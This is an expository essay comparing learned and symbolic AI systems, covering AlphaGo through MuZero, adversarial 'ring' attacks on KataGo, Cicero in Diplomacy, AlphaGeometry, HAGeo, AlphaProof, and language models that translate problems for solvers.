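DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. It used two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict human experts' moves and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. A tree search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine, then evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and quick simulated games.

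Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was simpler and learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues combine the two networks into one, which they write as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position with its recent history and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The output p gives a probability for every move, and v estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

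To choose a move, the program runs many simulations, 1,600 of them during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the result to the averages for all the moves that led there. At every step of the way, the program follows the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

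U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and Σ N(s, b) is the total over all legal moves b. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that those simulations reached after a, from the point of view of the player choosing. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave to a before any search, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have led to good positions so far, while U is higher for moves that the network rated highly or that the search has rarely tried.

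Suppose c is 1 and there are only two legal moves, A with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.2. The search has tried A 15 times, with an average value of 0.5, and B once, with a value of 0.4. That makes 16 visits, and the square root of 16 is 4.

| | Q + U for move A | Q + U for move B | Next move to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 visits | 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 / 16 = 0.70 | 0.4 + 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.80 | B |
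| After 17 visits | 0.5 + 0.8 × 4.12 / 16 = 0.71 | 0.1 + 0.2 × 4.12 / 3 = 0.37 | A |

The search tries B first, even though A has the higher probability and the better average. In this example, the position after B is worth −0.2, so B's average drops to 0.1 and the search goes back to A. When the simulations finish, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Training starts from random numbers. The program plays against itself and uses the search for every move. For each position, it stores the share of visits each move received, π, and the final result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts θ to make the following quantity smaller, where k is a small constant:

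(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network's estimate approaches the actual result, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search. The third keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns from moves better than its own. As the network improves, the search improves too, because it relies on the network.

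After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting what experts would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, it scored 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion. The network alone was a strong player, but searching during play added 2,130 points. Search contributed more than this figure shows, because the network had learned its moves by imitating the results of a search.

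Some of the improvement came from outside Go. DeepMind took the newer network design from image recognition research, and the design added more than 600 points to the rating.

### A general recipe and a narrow player

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that relied on the symmetry of Go. They used the resulting program, AlphaZero, to play Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). The search, the network design and almost all the training settings were the same for each game.

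AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and at Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess it examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It had no opening book or hand-written features, the kinds of knowledge that Deep Blue's team had put in by hand. Stockfish's developers later replaced their hand-written evaluation with a small neural network.

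*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. If so, it escaped the conflict between generality and power that Ernst and Newell had found in the General Problem Solver. But AlphaZero's generality lies in its training method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the networks can't be swapped because their inputs and outputs differ. The chess network takes in an 8 by 8 board with 119 layers of information and gives probabilities for 4,672 moves, while the Go network takes in a 19 by 19 board with 17 layers and gives probabilities for 362. If retraining for a new task counts as rebuilding, each trained network is about as narrow as Deep Blue.

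The method also has a limited range. People had to supply the complete rules, a way to represent the board and the moves, and a maximum length for chess and shogi games. The method relies on two players who take turns and can see the whole board, a definite result, and a simulator fast enough for tens of millions of practice games, including 44 million for chess.

General game playing competitions, which began in 2005, test programs on unfamiliar games. Each program receives the rules in a formal language and has to start playing soon afterwards without human help. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007 and 2008, relied on Monte Carlo tree search. It judged a move by playing the rest of the game many times, largely at random, and averaging the results. Such programs handle far more games than any trained AlphaZero network but play each much less well than a specialist. Like planners, they are solvers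 for a whole problem class, and a person still has to write down the rules.

Monte Carlo tree search came out of research on Go. Temporal-difference learning, which trains a program to predict later outcomes from its own successive estimates, first appeared in a program for checkers. Silver and colleagues point out that very similar algorithms later proved effective in robotics, industrial control and online recommendation. Reinforcement learning is now also used to train language models. These methods outlasted the game programs that first used them, which supports the claim that narrow projects can contribute to broader ones. It is less clear whether researchers would have found the same methods without the games.

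### MuZero without the rulebook

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what position each move would lead to. Its successor, MuZero, learned a model to use in place of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how a network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, the network predicts the next hidden state and any reward. It also predicts good moves and the likely result from each hidden state, and the search relies entirely on these predictions.

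Training only requires accuracy in the predictions that matter for choosing a move, so the hidden states don't have to resemble real positions. MuZero was superhuman at all three board games and set new records on Atari video games, for which the search had no rules to use.

MuZero still relied heavily on people and on the game itself. The game supplied the legal moves at the start of each search, carried out the chosen move and reported the score or the winner. People chose the set of possible actions and the form of the input, and they trained a new network for each game. MuZero made progress on learning what actions do, one of the open problems on Geffner's list, but people still defined the task and what counted as success.

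The method has had at least one use outside games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues, who applied MuZero to video compression, where a program decides how much data to use for each frame. They first had to turn compression into a kind of contest in which the program tried to beat its own earlier results.

### Attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program that beats every human at Go has mastered even that one game. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could find out how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't access the numbers inside the network.

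The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second adversary with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

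The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being good at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones, an enormous advantage. Other people have used the same trick against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

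KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then stopped winning, but it won again after the researchers trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo. They also tried their own defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The table gives the results of the ring attack, with the adversary trained further before each new defence.

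| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations per move, and running 10 million takes a powerful home computer more than an hour. More search and more practice both made the attack harder, but neither stopped it. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a different type of network, and ring attacks beat it too. They therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose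 its mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that these programs fail to represent rings, a feature that amateurs easily learn, may be slightly too strong. When Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a nearly identical position in which one stone broke it, a few parts of the network responded very differently. The network seems to detect the ring without correctly evaluating whether its stones are safe. Either way, practice with some rings did not teach it a rule that covered rings of other sizes and shapes, whereas a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

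The attacks show a difference between solvers and learners within a single problem class. A SAT solver may take too long on a hard formula, but its answers are no less reliable on unusual formulas. KataGo evaluated the positions that arise in its own games very well, but could be badly wrong about other Go positions.

### Cicero and the cost of adding language

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private messages, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a planner and finished in the top 10% of human players who played more than one game in an online league.

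Cicero's planner used the board and the conversation to predict what every player would do, then chose Cicero's moves. It passed the intended moves to the language model, which wrote messages to fit them. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) describes the language model's role as little more than translating the planner's predictions into dialogue. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes the role similarly in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was doing.

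Cicero's planner seems to account for most of its success. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and humans, totalling more than 200 hours of human play, and separated the tactical content of the messages from the rest of the language. Cicero consistently outplayed people in strategy but was limited in deception and persuasion, which the best human players rely on.

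Negotiation is a much broader activity than Go, but nearly every part of Cicero depended on Diplomacy. Its makers trained the language model on messages from past games of Diplomacy, and labelled the messages with the moves they referred to. The planner produced lists of legal moves on one map. Adapting Cicero to wage talks would require first defining what counts as a legal move in them, then replacing the training data, the planner and the link between them.

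More recent work starts from a general model instead. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents a harness that lets any language model play the full game without special training. The harness, which is the software that supplies the model with things such as prompts and memory, is specific to Diplomacy.

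## Which part of a hybrid theorem prover does the work?

Each part's contribution is easier to identify in a hybrid theorem prover than in a hybrid game program. The learned part suggests steps, and a solver or verifier handles their logical consequences. Researchers can remove or replace either part and rerun the system on the same problems. Most of the test problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students, covering algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

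### How AlphaGeometry works

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves theorems about points, lines and circles in the plane. Its two main parts are a deduction engine and a small language model (Trinh, Wu et al., 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

The engine is a solver that starts from the facts in the problem and applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. These rules can't do the arithmetic with angles, ratios and lengths that many olympiad proofs need, so Trinh and colleagues added algebraic rules that write each equality as a linear equation and solve the equations together. Given a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, they yield b = d, because both are halfway between a and c. The solver alternates between the geometric and algebraic rules, using the facts produced by each as input to the other,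 and usually finishes within seconds.

Many proofs also need a point that the problem doesn't mention. The engine can only reason about the points it has, and there are infinitely many others. When the engine can't find a proof, the language model proposes a new point and the engine searches again.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails, and the language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. The proof then goes as follows:

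1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint of BC.
2. AB = AC by assumption, and AD is a side of both triangle ABD and triangle ACD.
3. The two triangles have equal sides, so they are congruent, and angle ABD equals angle ACD.
4. D lies on BC, so these are the angles at B and C.

The language model contributed the midpoint, and the engine did the rest.

Hardly any geometry proofs existed in a form that a machine could check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training examples. A program produced nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the engine deduced whatever it could from them. For each conclusion, another procedure traced which facts and points the proof had used. In one case, the engine proved that line HA is perpendicular to BC using two points, D and E, that aren't needed to define either line. Trinh and colleagues moved such points from the problem into the proof,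 so this case became an example of a proof that adds two useful points.

This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved extra points. The language model trained on all of them, then again on just those with extra points. Everything it learned about geometry therefore came from the engine's output, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own search.

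### What the ablations measured

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. The geometric rules alone solved 7, and adding the algebraic rules raised this to 14. This engine solved 18 with hand-written heuristics for adding points, and 25 with the language model instead. They estimated that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9.

The comparison with the heuristics was reasonably fair in computing power. The heuristics ran on 250 parallel processors for an hour and a half per problem. AlphaGeometry's engine had 10,000 processors shared among all 30 problems, or about 333 per problem, and its language model used four graphics processors.

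The trained language model's contribution depends on what it is compared with. The full system solved 25 problems, which is 11 more than the engine solved alone and 7 more than it solved with hand-written heuristics. When GPT-4, a much larger general language model, suggested the points instead, the system solved 15, or 10 fewer. None of these gains is due to the trained model alone, because it only proposed points and could not have finished a proof in this set-up without the engine.

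AlphaGeometry had a smaller advantage over the engine with heuristics on easier problems. It solved 98.7 per cent of 231 problems from textbooks, regional contests and collections of famous theorems, while the engine with heuristics solved 92.2 per cent.

Trinh and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry found a more general version of a theorem from the 2004 olympiad. This came from the tracing procedure, not the language model. Tracing showed that the proof never used one of the conditions in the translated problem, so the theorem also held without it.

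### Doing without the network

A much older method can prove the theorem about triangle ABC without an extra point. In 1978 the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a way of turning geometry into polynomial equations. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption that AB = AC becomes

c(c − 2x) = 0

and the claim that the angles at B and C are equal becomes

y(c − 2x) = 0

Multiplying the left side of the second equation by c gives y times the left side of the first, which is zero. The claim therefore holds unless c is zero, which would put B and C in the same place. Wu's method does such eliminations systematically for much larger sets of equations and also finds the exceptions. The triangle theorem can be proved without a midpoint, but AlphaGeometry needed one because of the rules in its engine.

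In principle, Wu's method can settle any geometry problem whose assumptions and conclusion are polynomial equations, but the polynomials can become too large for the computer's memory. People also can't follow the resulting proof as they would an ordinary one. Trinh and colleagues reported that the method solved 10 of their 30 problems when given up to 48 hours for each.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method on a laptop and solved 15 of the 30 problems, all but one of them within five seconds. Their software could not express four of the problems, so the method solved 15 of the 26 it could attempt. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems, with no learned component and a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had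 missed, bringing their combined total to 27.

Part of the language model's apparent advantage therefore came from a weak baseline. Researchers who run an old method only for comparison have less reason to optimise it than people who want to show that it still works.

A more direct challenge came from Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their program, HAGeo, has an engine like AlphaGeometry's but no neural network. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds a few of these points and some random ones, then runs the engine again, making up to 4,096 attempts per problem.

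HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. When Duan and colleagues instead chose the extra points entirely at random, they solved 25. They put AlphaGeometry's score at 24, because one of its published proofs assumed without justification that three points lie on a line.

| Source of the extra points | Engine | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | AlphaGeometry's | 14 |
| None, with Wu's method run alongside | AlphaGeometry's | 21 |
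| GPT-4 | AlphaGeometry's | 15 |
| Hand-written heuristics | AlphaGeometry's | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | AlphaGeometry's | 24 or 25 |
| None | HAGeo's | 15 |
| Random choice | HAGeo's | 25 |
| Coincidences in the diagram | HAGeo's | 28 |

HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, but without extra points it solves only one more problem. Adding random points lets it solve ten more. Speed helps mainly by allowing more attempts, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the result to the engine and the rest to the source of points.

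### Were the comparisons fair?

AlphaGeometry and HAGeo used different engines, so the random-points result does not show that AlphaGeometry's language model was no better than chance. HAGeo's engine is faster and can handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's can't. A fair test of the language model would compare its suggestions with random ones on the same engine, with the same number of attempts.

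Duan and colleagues also built a larger test of 409 problems, on average harder than the original 30. AlphaGeometry solved 177, random points solved 204 and HAGeo solved 263. Random points and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem. Of the 136 hardest problems, AlphaGeometry and random points each solved 15, while HAGeo solved 35. But to fit AlphaGeometry onto one machine with 64 processor cores, Duan and colleagues had to cut its search from 512 promising lines at a time to 16, and from 16 rounds to 8. They also limited each engine run to 60 seconds, which disadvantages slower engines.

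The comparison is therefore an unfair measure of the language model. It is much better evidence that olympiad geometry does not require a neural network. HAGeo needed no training or graphics processor, and it made fewer attempts on the original 30 problems than AlphaGeometry did.

The comparison between HAGeo and random points is better controlled, since both used the same engine and the same number of attempts. HAGeo solved 28 problems on the small test and 263 on the large one, compared with 25 and 204 using random points. Choosing good points clearly helps, but it can be done with a short list of rules.

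The original test contains only 30 problems, so a lead of one or two means little. Trinh and colleagues selected problems that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express, and anyone designing heuristics in 2025 could study all of them beforehand. But HAGeo also solved the geometry problems it tried from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads, each within 20 seconds, so its rules probably don't work only on the old test.

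The heuristics depend on people knowing which coincidences in a diagram tend to be useful. AlphaGeometry's language model learned what to add to a diagram by training on random ones, without human examples. Learning this way makes little difference to its skill at geometry, but it could matter for generality, since the same training method might work in a field where nobody has good heuristics. Trinh and colleagues list what such a field would need: formal definitions of its objects, a generator of random problems, a deduction engine and a procedure for tracing proofs. They say that building powerful engines for other fields requires deep expertise. With a learned model, experts would not have to write heuristics, but they would still have to do most of the other work.

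### The limits of a formal language

AlphaGeometry's language had nine kinds of statement, such as "these two segments are equally long" and "these four points lie on one circle". *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this language could express 66 per cent of the geometry problems set at the IMO from 2000 to 2024. For AlphaGeometry 2, the researchers added statements about moving points and about sums of angles or lengths, and questions that ask for the size of an angle, which raised the share to 88 per cent. The language still can't express problems about solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points.

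Chervonyi and colleagues made a test of 50 problems from the 45 geometry problems in those years by splitting some in two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50, compared with 27 for the first version. AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone solved 16. Six of the eight problems it failed couldn't be expressed in its language, so it solved 42 of the 44 that could.

The first version's language covered only 33 of the 50 problems, so at least 9 of the 15 that AlphaGeometry 2 gained could not have been expressed in it. Much of the added range came from people extending the language by hand, as George Ernst had done for the General Problem Solver, which became somewhat less powerful as a result. AlphaGeometry 2 became both broader and stronger, but its developers had also improved the engine, the search and the language model.

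Some of Chervonyi and colleagues' experiments separate the language models' suggestions from the search around them. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems, and 26 of those required adding extra points to the diagram. Using only the language models' single most likely suggestions, with no further search, the system solved 2 of the 26. With 32 varied suggestions, still without further search, it solved 9. A simpler version with the first AlphaGeometry's set-up solved 38 of the 50 problems, 22 more than the engine alone. The full system solved four more than that by having several language models explore different lines of search and share the facts that the engine had proved. The language models' first suggestion was usually not enough, and the system relied on the engine to test many suggestions.

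AlphaGeometry 2 also has a faster engine. On 25 problems that need extra points, it finished its deductions in an average of 3.4 seconds, compared with about 1,180 for the old engine. As with HAGeo, the added speed did little to help the engine solve problems alone. It solved 15 of the original 30, while the full system solved all 30.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, covers much more of mathematics because it uses a broader formal language, Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program, called the kernel, verifies every proof. Lean also comes with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

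Someone proving a theorem in Lean gives it commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that there is a prime larger than n. One tactic can define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. It then remains to show that p is prime and larger than n. Introducing p has the same role as adding the midpoint D did in the triangle. Some tactics are themselves small solvers, including one that settles questions of linear arithmetic.

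*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats this process as a one-player game. A position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's chooses which lines to follow. The main change to the search concerns steps that split a goal into several. Unlike alternative moves in a game, these goals must all be dealt with for the proof to succeed, so the search favours the one that looks hardest.

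The network first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib. The next stage was reinforcement learning, which required many different theorems to practise on, unlike chess, where every game starts from the same position. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, often with several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on its successes. Even a wrong translation was useful, because Lean could still check a proof of the resulting statement.

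If search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can practise on variants of it. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. An automatic procedure makes further changes, bringing the total to hundreds of thousands of related statements. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

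Hubert and colleagues measured how much each kind of extra effort adds. Their tests included 258 past IMO problems outside geometry and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The table gives the average computing time per problem on one of Google's specialised chips.

| Effort per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
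| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer solved about another tenth of the problems in each test, but the earlier training had a larger effect. By the end of the main training, AlphaProof solved about 30 per cent of the IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. The network therefore contributed much more than in AlphaGeometry, where a solver carried out the deductions and random points may have worked nearly as well as the network's.

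Lean's contribution is harder to quantify. Removing Lean would also remove the moves, the test of success and the training reward, so there would be no comparable system left to measure.

AlphaProof's results also varied by subject. With the most practice, it solved 75.7 per cent of the number theory problems and 72.6 per cent of the algebra, but only 20.3 per cent of the combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. The translator was also weaker on combinatorics. On a set of 50 IMO problems, it translated 81.3 per cent of the algebra correctly, but only 33.3 per cent of the combinatorics. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer good combinatorics problems to learn from, though the subject could simply be harder for it.

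### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. Their score of 28 out of 42 points was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold. The announcement began with the prospect of AGI capable of advanced mathematical reasoning.

AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem. These included the sixth problem, the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the third and fifth problems, both in combinatorics. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems.

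People and another language model also did some of the work. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, and the fifth was so awkward that they had not managed it by the end of the first day. Hubert and colleagues had consulted the two independent judges, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems. Hubert and colleagues also point out that contestants may receive the problems translated into their own language.

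This comparison is a little generous, because a translator working between human languages doesn't have to settle every ambiguity or rebuild the problem from a fixed set of definitions. But the score may not have depended on the human translation. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on the first, second and sixth problems, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Four of the problems required finding an answer, such as all functions with some property, as well as proving it. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then had ten minutes to try to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98 per cent to the second, but only 7 per cent to the sixth.

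The silver-medal score therefore came from two provers, a general language model, and people who wrote the formulations and decided which prover should get which problem. AlphaProof accounted for a large share of it. Its proofs of the three problems, unlike the extra points in geometry, did not come from an engine that could have supplied most of the steps itself.

### Outside the formal language

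AlphaGeometry can't solve a problem that its formal language can't express. The first version's language model has a vocabulary of 757 items and trained only on formal geometry, so it can't read problems in English. AlphaGeometry 2 uses Gemini to translate them, which worked for 33 of the 44 problems that its formal language can express, but translation can't help with problems outside that language.

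AlphaProof's range is much wider, since Lean can in principle express almost any mathematics. In practice, AlphaProof is limited by what Lean's library, Mathlib, contains. In 2024, Mathlib lacked so many notions from olympiad geometry, such as the circle inscribed in a triangle, that Hubert and colleagues found it impractical to state many of the questions in Lean. This is why they needed AlphaGeometry 2. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians often have to invent new ones.

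AlphaProof is somewhat harder to classify because it practises on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Retraining a system for a new task counts as rebuilding it if people arrange the retraining, but AlphaProof's runs automatically once someone has supplied the problem in Lean. It can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar theorem without expert help. The retrained network is specialised in that problem and closely related ones, and every step of the adaptation depends on Lean to check the attempted proofs.

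Later provers have given more of the work to language models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists several that followed AlphaProof in using Lean, including DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Seed-Prover, and says that such systems relied heavily on verification to produce training data and guide their search. Hubert and colleagues describe DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina as mixing ordinary-language explanations with formal steps, whereas AlphaProof outputs only tactics.

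At the 2025 IMO, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard by writing complete proofs in ordinary language. These systems needed no translation into Lean, so the limits of Mathlib no longer determined which problems they could attempt. But their solutions lacked the guarantee of a formal proof, so people had to read them to check whether they were correct.

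## Does access to solvers make a language model more general?

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof each work in one formal language, which their developers chose. A general language model can use many solvers, provided it can write in their languages. The model reads a problem in ordinary words and writes the formulation, which an expert would otherwise have to write. The solver then computes an answer, and the model puts it back into ordinary words.

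### One puzzle, two formulations

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Ella are choosing seats at a round table, with seats numbered 1 to 5 in order. Ana takes seat 1 and Dev takes seat 4. Cara wants to sit next to Ana. Ben must not sit next to Ana or Cara.

To use a constraint solver, the language model can give each person a variable (A, B, C, D and E) whose value is a seat number. It also has to define "next to" as having seat numbers that differ by 1 or by 4, because seat 5 is beside seat 1 at a round table. The accompanying table compares this formulation with one that leaves out the difference of 4.

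| In words | Correct formulation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has seat 1, Dev has seat 4 | A = 1, D = 4 | A = 1, D = 4 |
| Nobody shares a seat | all five values differ | all five values differ |
| Cara sits next to Ana | C and A differ by 1 or 4 | C and A differ by 1 |
| Ben doesn't sit next to Ana | B and A don't differ by 1 or 4 | B and A don't differ by 1 |
| Ben doesn't sit next to Cara | B and C don't differ by 1 or 4 | B and C don't differ by 1 |
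| Solver's answer, seats 1 to 5 | Ana, Ella, Ben, Dev, Cara | Ana, Cara, Ella, Dev, Ben |

In the correct version, Cara must have seat 2 or 5. Ben can't have either of those, and Dev is in seat 4, so Ben gets seat 3. That rules out seat 2 for Cara, so the only seating that works puts her in seat 5 and Ella in seat 2.

The mistranslation would be correct for five chairs in a row. It forces Cara into seat 2, which keeps Ben out of seat 3 and puts him in seat 5, next to Ana at the round table. The solver can prove that this is the only seating that satisfies the formulation, and it would reject the correct one. It gives no error message because the formulation is a valid description of a different problem. Checking the answer against the original wording would expose the mistake, but only if the checker remembers that the table is round.

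### Language models as translators

LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a classical planner as its solver. A person first defines the problem class by describing the available actions and their effects in PDDL, the standard language for planners. The language model then reads a description of a particular problem and writes only its starting situation and goal in PDDL.

Logic-LM, from the same year, covers several kinds of logical problem. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes how a language model translates ordinary language into logical formulas and a symbolic program computes the solution. Belle and Marcus consider this an effective remedy for made-up answers from language models, particularly in mathematics and puzzles. Logic-LM can also pass the solver's error messages back to the language model for another attempt, which helps with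 errors such as a misplaced bracket but wouldn't have helped Ben.

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a different division of work, called LLM-Modulo. The language model suggests a complete plan, separate programs check it, and any problems they find go back to the language model until a plan passes. The language model can also help draft the formal description that the checkers use, which people then correct. The paper's title begins "LLMs Can't Plan", a claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks have since made hard to defend. The checkers are still useful because a language model's plan isn't guaranteed to be correct.

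Early language models were poor at translating sentences into formal languages. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a 2023 test in which GPT-3 had to translate a question into the language of Cyc, Douglas Lenat's common-sense knowledge base. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's statements looked convincing and at first amazed the Cyc team, but in one statement the date was touching the object.

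Newer models translate problems much more accurately. The translators used with AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof correctly translated most of the geometry and algebra problems, but not most of the combinatorics problems. Errors of meaning were still the main obstacle in Song and Cohen's constraint models. All these tests used problems that somebody had already stated completely.

Describing a situation from camera images is harder, because nobody has listed the relevant facts. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model that can also process images explores its surroundings and builds a description of the starting situation. A search algorithm then looks for a plan, using PDDL rules about what each action does. With this help, fairly small models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, substantially outperformed larger ones that chose actions directly from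 images. The search can only use actions that the rules allow, so the language model doesn't have to work out what is possible at every step. Like LLM+P, the system needs those rules before it can plan.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using one spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. George Ernst gave it to the General Problem Solver in the 1960s, and it has since become a disputed test of language models.

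To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 onto it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, so T(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The models had to write out the moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without using code, and they began to fail at seven or eight disks. The paper argues that the errors came too early to be explained by the solutions becoming too long to write. With eight disks, the first wrong move was around the 40th, and with ten disks it was usually within the first 100.

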